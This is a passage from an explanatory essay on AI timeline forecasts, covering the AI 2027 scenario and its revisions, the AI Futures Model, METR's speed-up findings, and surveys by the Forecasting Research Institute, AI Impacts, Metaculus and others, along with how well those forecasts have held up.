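Many readers took the title as the date the authors expected. In a note added that November, the authors explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. A median can be later than the most likely year because there is no limit to how late AI might arrive. Someone who gives 2027 a 25% chance and spreads the other 75% thinly over the following decades has 2027 as the most likely year but a median in the 2030s.

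Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, reported in the Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing the scenario. Alexander suggested reading it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that events had about a one in five chance of moving at least that quickly.

*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this to about 75%. The result depends on how they average the predictions. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while taking the predictions individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

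### How automation feeds back into progress

In December 2025 the group replaced the forecasting model behind the scenario. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates AI research in three stages:

1. AI gradually takes over coding, until the company has an Automated Coder.
2. AI improves at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results, a skill the group calls research taste. When AI matches the best human researcher at this, the company has a Superhuman AI Researcher.
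3. AI does all the research and improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

The feedback runs through all three stages. Better coding AI lets the company run experiments sooner, and better research taste lets it learn more from each one. The extra research makes software more efficient, which raises effective compute and produces more capable AI. Automating coding helps less and less, because the company still has limited compute for experiments.

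In the fastest simulations, AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find, so progress keeps accelerating even without more chips. In others, the explosion stalls until the company gets more computation. Davidson and Houlden's r describes the same balance, but they estimate it from trends in software efficiency, while the AI Futures Project estimates how much better AI is getting at research decisions.

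The group defines artificial superintelligence as AI that is better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by a gap twice as large as the one between the best humans and the median professional. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that it would arrive within a year of the Automated Coder and a 60% chance within three years. His estimates were higher than the model's 26% and 43%, partly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips.

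With median inputs, the new model put the superhuman coder in 2032, while the old one had put it in 2027 or 2028. The group now expected AI to speed up research much less before it could do all of the coding, and this revised assumption explained more of the change than new data did. Kokotajlo still felt intuitively that the Automated Coder was no more than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model and moved his dates later.

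### Growth that speeds up by assumption

Until August 2026 the group forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizon. The model calculates how much effective compute AI needs to reach a chosen time horizon and when the company will have that much. Forecasters have to make difficult judgements about how long a task an Automated Coder could complete and whether each doubling of the time horizon will take as long as the last.

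In June 2025, the pseudonymous blogger titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* criticized the group's answer to the question about doublings. Much of the critique concerns the faster-than-exponential curve for the time horizon, as *The practical value of flawed models* explains. In the version of the *AI 2027* model with that curve, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

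A curve like this reaches infinity on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes four months, infinitely many fit into 40 months, whether today's time horizon is a minute or a week. Even the time to a finite target depends surprisingly little on how capable AI is now. Suppose that an Automated Coder needs a time horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours:

| Time horizon today | Time to reach one year if every doubling takes four months | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
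|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 38 months | 25 months |
| 3 minutes | 61 months | 32 months |

Making today's AI sixty times worse delays the date by almost two years on the exponential curve, but by only seven months on the accelerating one. The early date therefore depends largely on the choice of curve.

Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed that titotal had found some mistakes and offered a $500 bounty, but they rejected the main conclusion. They argue that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the time horizon must become infinite and can't keep following an ordinary exponential curve. That is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun, or that each doubling should be 10% shorter than the last rather than 2%.

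*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes many of the disagreements to different views about how closely a forecaster's calculations and graphs should match past data, and argues that titotal is too strict in places. Past data can't settle much about this curve, though, because a slight acceleration is hard to distinguish from a steady trend until several more doublings have happened.

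The choice of inputs also matters, as the April 2026 revision shows. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates earlier because METR's new measurements showed faster growth. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

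Steady doubling from a time horizon of three hours would take about five years under his old assumptions and just over three under the new ones. The difference is a little more than the year and a half by which his median moved. Roughly six to nine months of it comes from the lower requirement, which was based on a judgement about how good one model seemed.

### Coding speed-up and revenue

By August the group regarded the time horizon as a weak basis for a date. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that an Automated Coder might not correspond to any finite time horizon, and that disagreements about the shape of the curve led to vastly different predictions. They kept the time-horizon method and added two others, which use coding speed-up and revenue.

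They prefer coding speed-up, the factor by which AI makes a company's software engineers faster. A speed-up of 1 means no help at all, so they track the amount above 1 and assume it grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs were:

- AI currently makes engineers twice as fast.
- The amount above 1 doubles every five months.
- An Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast.

The amount above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. A target speed-up is easier to choose than a target time horizon, but the present speed-up is very uncertain. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of 4 in an April survey.

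| Speed-up in August 2026 | Automated Coder, doubling every 3.5 months | Automated Coder, doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | July 2028 | May 2029 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4 | May 2027 | September 2027 |

The 3.5-month doubling time also comes from Anthropic's staff, whose estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. That is a doubling every two months, but the group lengthened it to 3.5 because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo expects staff to exaggerate, but argues that this doesn't affect the growth rate unless they now exaggerate more than before. It is possible that they do. His own estimate is five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the doubling was slower.

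The group extrapolates the leading AI company's annual revenue to the level it might reach when the company has an Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Companies publish or leak their revenue, so it is easier to measure than a speed-up. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company devotes to its customers, and nobody knows how much revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder.

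In the full model, each method sets the capability level, measured in effective compute, that an AI must reach to count as an Automated Coder. The simulation then works out when the company reaches that level, accounting for how much AI's own work speeds up progress. Each forecaster gives the three methods different weights.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo almost the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs to each method himself, which weakens the agreement as evidence. He and his co-authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked numbers that fitted their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first.

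Lifland was also much less certain than Kokotajlo, which their medians don't show. Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070, because he allowed more for data shortages and mistakes in the model. From August the group stated explicitly that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and so leave out the chance that governments or companies slow it down.

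### The November update

Less than three months later, METR's report pointed to a result that had been very unlikely under the model. METR reported that the pace of progress had doubled and attributed 80% of the increase to AI. From this, Lifland and his co-authors inferred that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. (On a logarithmic scale, an 80% share gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74, rather than 1.8.) Even in Kokotajlo's August forecast, the group's most aggressive, a figure that high by November had less than a 4% chance.

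If software supplies half of progress, Greenblatt's formula with a weight of 0.55 for labour implies that researchers would have to be about five times as productive to make all progress 1.7 times as fast.

By this figure, AI's contribution to research was also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, the group had found it lagging much further behind the scenario than the other quantities it tracked. AI improved during the autumn, but most of the reversal probably came from a new estimate of this contribution, which had been hard to observe.

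Lifland and colleagues then dated the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| What the method extrapolates | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Research taste, at the recent rate of AI progress with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| The productivity gains that staff report, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
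| The rise in how much each extra point on the capabilities index speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of an explosion on fixed hardware | During 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match the 1.7-fold figure | February 2027 |

The extrapolation of research taste is probably the most informative, because it gives a date in 2027 without assuming that the feedback gets stronger. But it does assume that the recent pace is real and will last for most of a year, and it needs an estimate of AI's current research taste, which is harder to measure than coding ability. In August the group cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans, but only on tasks with checkable answers.

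Davidson's model assumes an explosion, so it can't help show whether one will happen. The estimate from staff reports gives the latest date even though staff probably exaggerate. Lifland and his co-authors think an exponential curve may be too cautious an assumption for that estimate, so the two errors could partly cancel out.

February 2027 was only three months away when the AI Futures Project published that date. The group got it by running the August model with many combinations of inputs and keeping the simulations in which AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. In the typical simulation they kept, AI already matched the median human researcher's taste in September. In most of them, AI's contribution also rose very steeply during 2026. When the group also required the speedup to have been 1.2 times in May, the growth was gentler and the date moved later.

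Keeping only those simulations treats an uncertain estimate as a fact. At the low end of METR's range, the factor would be only 1.24. For someone who believed the August forecast, raising the chance that the 1.7 was real from 4% to 50% would require METR's report to be 24 times as likely if the 1.7 was real as it would be otherwise.

The 4% was arguably too low in the first place. The group had already warned that many of the model's inputs were guesses, and OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of acceleration. But if the model was so wrong that this result came as a surprise, its simulations are also a poor guide to what happens next. Lifland and his co-authors looked for the source of the error without reaching strong conclusions, and warned that they had published quickly and might have made mistakes.

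Their overall forecast uses all the methods, so it is less extreme than February. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. They define this as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which would let it automate all white-collar work. This ability is much broader than AI research, and the model converts between the two only roughly.

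Naam thinks real research data contradict several forecasts, including the group's recent updates. The November methods rely less on METR's time horizon than *AI 2027* did, so his figures for OpenAI and Google don't directly refute them. But the figures are relevant to the assumption that faster progress on well-specified tasks will carry over to research judgement within a year.

### Other forecasters in November

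Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast at about the same time. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it could plausibly come in 2027. He expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly a couple of months.

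METR's report was only part of his reason. He also cites OpenAI's figures on its own researchers. The heaviest tenth of AI users among them went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. This shows that they find the agents worth paying for, but not how much the agents speed up research.

His comparison with mathematics persuaded him more. Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company mostly wants a training recipe that works.

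He uses the transformer as an example. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because many researchers had already seen how useful attention, one of its main mechanisms, could be. If so, even a major breakthrough might need only persistence and wide reading, which AI has. But it is easy to see which ideas belonged together once someone has combined them. An automated search that relied on small tests might have missed the transformer too.

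Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, gave the most alarming forecast. He had written one of the best-known arguments for a slow takeoff. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that in November, speaking in a personal capacity, he said there was "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. He said this because he thinks AI is on course for very rapid progress very soon, before developers have made it safe or secure enough. He wants them to pause until they have.

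Christiano was describing a risk, so his six-month figure isn't a median forecast for any milestone. Mother Jones found that most people who worry about AI still think such extreme dangers are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

Zvi Mowshowitz moved his forecast less. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. If nobody slows AI down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to such a researcher by the end of 2028.

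Mowshowitz agrees that the other forecasters moved in the right direction, but thinks METR mostly confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR published. Mowshowitz had already made his large revisions by then, so he made only minor ones after METR's report. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. When growth is this fast, a small error in estimating how quickly it accelerates can move the date a long way in either direction.

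## What surveys and forecasting platforms say

Most larger groups of forecasters expect human-level AI later than the AI Futures Project does. But they forecast different milestones, and the main surveys all took place before METR published its findings about Anthropic in November 2026.

### Dates for human-level AI

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It puts the same questions to superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked both groups how likely it is that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It also asked what year this would happen, if it does.

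The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

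Experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80%. If it happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

The experts disagree a lot, which these medians don't show. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that, on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of the panel's experts gave a probability of 81% and another quarter gave 30%.

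AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI venues. It announced the results of its fourth survey in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses in December 2024, and about 10% of the researchers replied. It analysed 1,580 answers after removing people it had invited by mistake, and published the results in September 2026.

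The survey asks about high-level machine intelligence, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers gave a 50% chance of this by 2042. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Researchers who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to answer the survey, which would make the estimated date too early. But the leading companies now publish less at these venues, so the survey probably includes too few of their staff, who tend to expect faster progress.

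Metaculus is a website where anyone can register and make forecasts. On 26 July 2026, its median dates were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The weaker milestone requires a system to pass a text-based Turing test, do well on exam-style questions and learn an old video game. The stronger one requires a harder Turing test and a robot that can assemble a model car. Neither requires AI to outperform professionals in every occupation, which helps explain the early dates.

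The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026 about when AGI would arrive, meaning a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The median answer therefore falls between 2029 and 2031. Even if these researchers were a random sample, a figure like 22.3% could easily be off by eight percentage points.

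| Forecasters | Asked | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if most panelists agree before 2100 that it exists | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, published researchers | December 2024 | High-level machine intelligence | 2042 |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 forecasters | Up to July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
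| Metaculus, about 1,800 forecasters | Up to July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Cybernews, 103 researchers | October 2026 | AGI, loosely defined | 2029–2031 |

Harder milestones don't always get later dates. High-level machine intelligence includes physical work and the expert panel's AGI doesn't, yet AI Impacts' respondents gave it a date eight years earlier than the panel gave AGI. They also answered 16 months before the panel, when AI was much less capable. Much of the difference must therefore come from who answered and how each survey phrased the question.

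### What the panel's 2050 leaves out

The panel's median of 2050 doesn't mean that it gives AGI an even chance by 2050. It applies only if most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the experts give that an 80% chance. Half of 80% is 40%, so the overall probability by 2050 is about 40%. The same calculation works for the other dates the experts gave:

| Year | Probability, if most panelists agree before 2100 | Overall probability |
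|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. That is halfway between the conditional probabilities for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is about 2057.

These figures are approximate because the product of two medians needn't equal the median of the products. Suppose three panelists put the chance of AGI arriving before 2100 at 30%, 80% and 95%, and the chance of it arriving by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, at 20%, 90% and 50%. The medians, 80% and 50%, multiply to 40%. But the panelists' overall probabilities for 2050 are 6%, 72% and 47.5%, which have a median of 47.5%. Calculating the error for the real panel would require the individual answers.

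AI Impacts' estimate of 2042 doesn't assume that high-level machine intelligence will ever arrive, although its question does assume that science continues without major disruption. It is therefore fairer to compare 2042 with 2057, which puts the two surveys about 15 years apart instead of eight.

The panel's date also depends on when most panelists agree that AGI meets the definition, which could be years after it first exists. In the Cybernews poll, more than a fifth of researchers thought AGI already existed under a looser definition, while others expected it to take more than five years.

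*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises other questions that the institute put to its panel, known as LEAP. These ask what share of panelists will later agree that a scenario has come true, rather than how likely the scenario is. Someone who answers 25% might think there is a one in four chance that the scenario will clearly happen, or they might be certain that the outcome will be ambiguous and that a quarter of the panel will say the scenario came true. The AGI question does ask for a probability, but it is the probability that people will agree AGI has arrived.

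### All tasks and all occupations

AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In the December 2024 survey, the date for an even chance was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. In the 2023 survey, the gap was 69 years.

This gap is hard to make sense of. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. Differences between respondents can't easily explain the gap either, because AI Impacts assigns the questions at random.

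80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that respondents may imagine a world where AI is better at everything but people still work in a few jobs, such as the priesthood. The survey's instructions are to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, and to consider whether machines could do the work rather than whether anyone would use them. This explanation therefore works only if many respondents overlooked the instructions. The article also suggests that respondents may not have thought carefully about the questions.

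The order of the questions may also matter. Before asking about all occupations, AI Impacts asks about several particular jobs and about one that the respondent expects to be among the last to be automated. That could make people think of the jobs that are hardest to automate, while the phrase "every task" may make them think of AI's general rate of progress.

Another difference in wording has a smaller effect. AI Impacts asks some people for the year in which a probability reaches a given level, and others for the probability by a given year. People asked for a year tend to give earlier forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) combines the answers to both versions from the 2023 survey.

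If changing "task" to "occupation" in the question can shift researchers' answers by more than half a century, they probably don't have a settled date in mind. The survey is better evidence that many researchers take human-level AI seriously than that it will arrive in 2042.

Neither version is about when an intelligence explosion could begin, which requires only automated AI research. Someone could expect an explosion in 2030 and the last occupation to be automated in 2098 without contradicting themselves.

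### How abrupt the change might be

Few surveys ask how quickly AI would improve after reaching human level. AI Impacts has done so since 2016, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that the questions have stayed nearly identical. In the 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents, researchers gave these median probabilities:

| After high-level machine intelligence | Within two years | Within 30 years |
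|---|---|---|
| Global technological progress becomes dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten | 20% | 80% |
| AI becomes vastly better than people at all professions | 10% | 60% |

The typical respondent therefore expected very large changes, but not sudden ones. These answers fit a takeoff lasting decades, like the one Kurzweil described, much better than one lasting months.

The survey also presented an argument for an intelligence explosion: if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. The median respondent gave the argument "about an even chance" of being broadly correct, and 54% gave it at least that chance.

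80,000 Hours summarises the researchers' view as about a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion once AI can do all tasks. This slightly overstates what they said. The argument claims only that the feedback *could* speed up progress, so someone could find it broadly correct and still think an explosion unlikely. This may partly explain why the probability of a dramatic speedup within two years was only 20%, although the argument also allows more time, at five years.

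Interviews give a better idea of why researchers disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies and nine were academics. Ten came through personal contacts or recommendations, and others had written about self-improving AI, so the group was unusually interested in the subject.

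Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported that all but two of the study's 25 participants said automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. The study itself found only that all but two were comfortable discussing an explosion, or at least speculating about one, as if it would follow naturally from automated research. The two exceptions disliked the term.

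Researchers who were willing to discuss an explosion did not necessarily expect one. In 16 of the interviews, researchers expressed doubts about explosive growth because of technical constraints. Limited computation came up in 11 interviews and limited data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, which they often expected to be harder to automate. Two thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad.

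Twenty of the 25 considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They could think this without expecting an intelligence explosion, because an unlikely event can be an urgent risk if it would be bad enough.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company staff said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong. Some participants said that the companies attract believers and have a financial reason to exaggerate. But academics also have reasons to sound sceptical. One PhD student said that raising the subject could make a person look like "a bit of a crackpot". The study included too few people from each group to measure this divide across the field.

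In the Cybernews poll, which covered self-improvement more directly, 26.2% of the researchers thought AI could already improve itself, and another 21.4% expected this within two years. But the poll's definition required only that a system help create a better version of itself, which could then continue with little human involvement. Researchers could disagree about how much help counts and how much human involvement is too much, so the poll doesn't show how many of them expect an intelligence explosion.

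A pilot study by METR asked forecasters how likely it was that progress would speed up enough over the next few years to fit six years of progress, as measured from 2018 to 2024, into two. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the median was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The estimate rose to 18% if AI first outperformed human researchers on projects that take a month. This is probably the superforecasters' figure, since the specialists started at 20%.

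Six years of progress in two years is three times the earlier pace, which is the top of METR's range for Anthropic in 2026. But Anthropic is one company, and it would have to keep up that pace for two years to match the scenario.

Davidson and Houlden's simulation gives a 57% chance of three years of progress in one year, which is also three times the usual pace. But the simulation starts after AI has taken over all AI research, while the superforecasters' condition requires only that AI do better on month-long projects, so the two figures are closer than they look. METR's study was also a pilot, so it is better evidence that forecasters can answer such a question than of what forecasters in general believe.

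### How well the panels have predicted AI so far

Nobody can score the forecasts for AGI yet, but some of the shorter-range ones have already turned out to be too slow:

- Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the expert panel forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon afterwards GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.
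- In April and May 2026, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey had even closed.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. It had already reached $100 billion by July, as Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, points out.

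In an earlier study, the institute found that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks. The programming result is less dramatic than it sounds because the test had only 15 problems, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the best earlier models solved one each.

The time-horizon forecasts are also hard to reconcile with each other. The longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began, so it would have to double about every seven months to reach the forecast 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. At that rate it would pass eight hours in autumn 2027. Yet the median expert gave 2030 as the year by which there was an even chance of reaching eight hours, while superforecasters gave 2028, which is closer to the trend. The experts seem to have expected the recent trend to continue for a few months and then slow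 sharply.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026. Mathematicians haven't fully validated it, but Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

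Todd found that the leaders of AI companies did better than the panels and were only slightly too optimistic. Things they expected within six months usually happened within six to eighteen months. But the comparison covers a period of unusually fast AI progress, when anyone who habitually forecasts fast progress would look good. The five misses also share a cause, so they are weaker evidence of bad judgement than five unrelated misses would be. Todd attributes some of his own errors to doubting that the faster trend since 2024 would last.

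A forecaster who underestimates benchmark scores may still be right about when AGI will arrive, because performance on real work can lag far behind those scores, as Naam found using figures from OpenAI and Google. Someone could expect high scores next year and still think unclear goals, missing data or unreliable behaviour would delay AGI for decades.

The panels have also done better on economic effects. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on employment or GDP by 2026, and Todd agrees they were right. They expected AI to assist with about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%, a much smaller error than in mathematics.

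The errors do matter if forecasters got their AGI dates by extrapolating the same slow progress, because they should then move those dates earlier as the results come in. The published researchers have done so in every survey since 2016. The expert panel has moved only a little on a related question, which asks how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is 8, agriculture is 9 and the rise of humans is 10. Among experts who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. In 2026 the experts gave an 11% chance of a 10, the level that would best fit an intelligence explosion that transformed human life.

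The track record is an even weaker guide to whether an explosion will happen. The panels underestimated how fast AI would improve during a period when people still directed most of the research and companies kept buying more chips. Even if they were wrong about every benchmark, they could still be right that a shortage of computing power for experiments would keep the feedback loop from sustaining itself.
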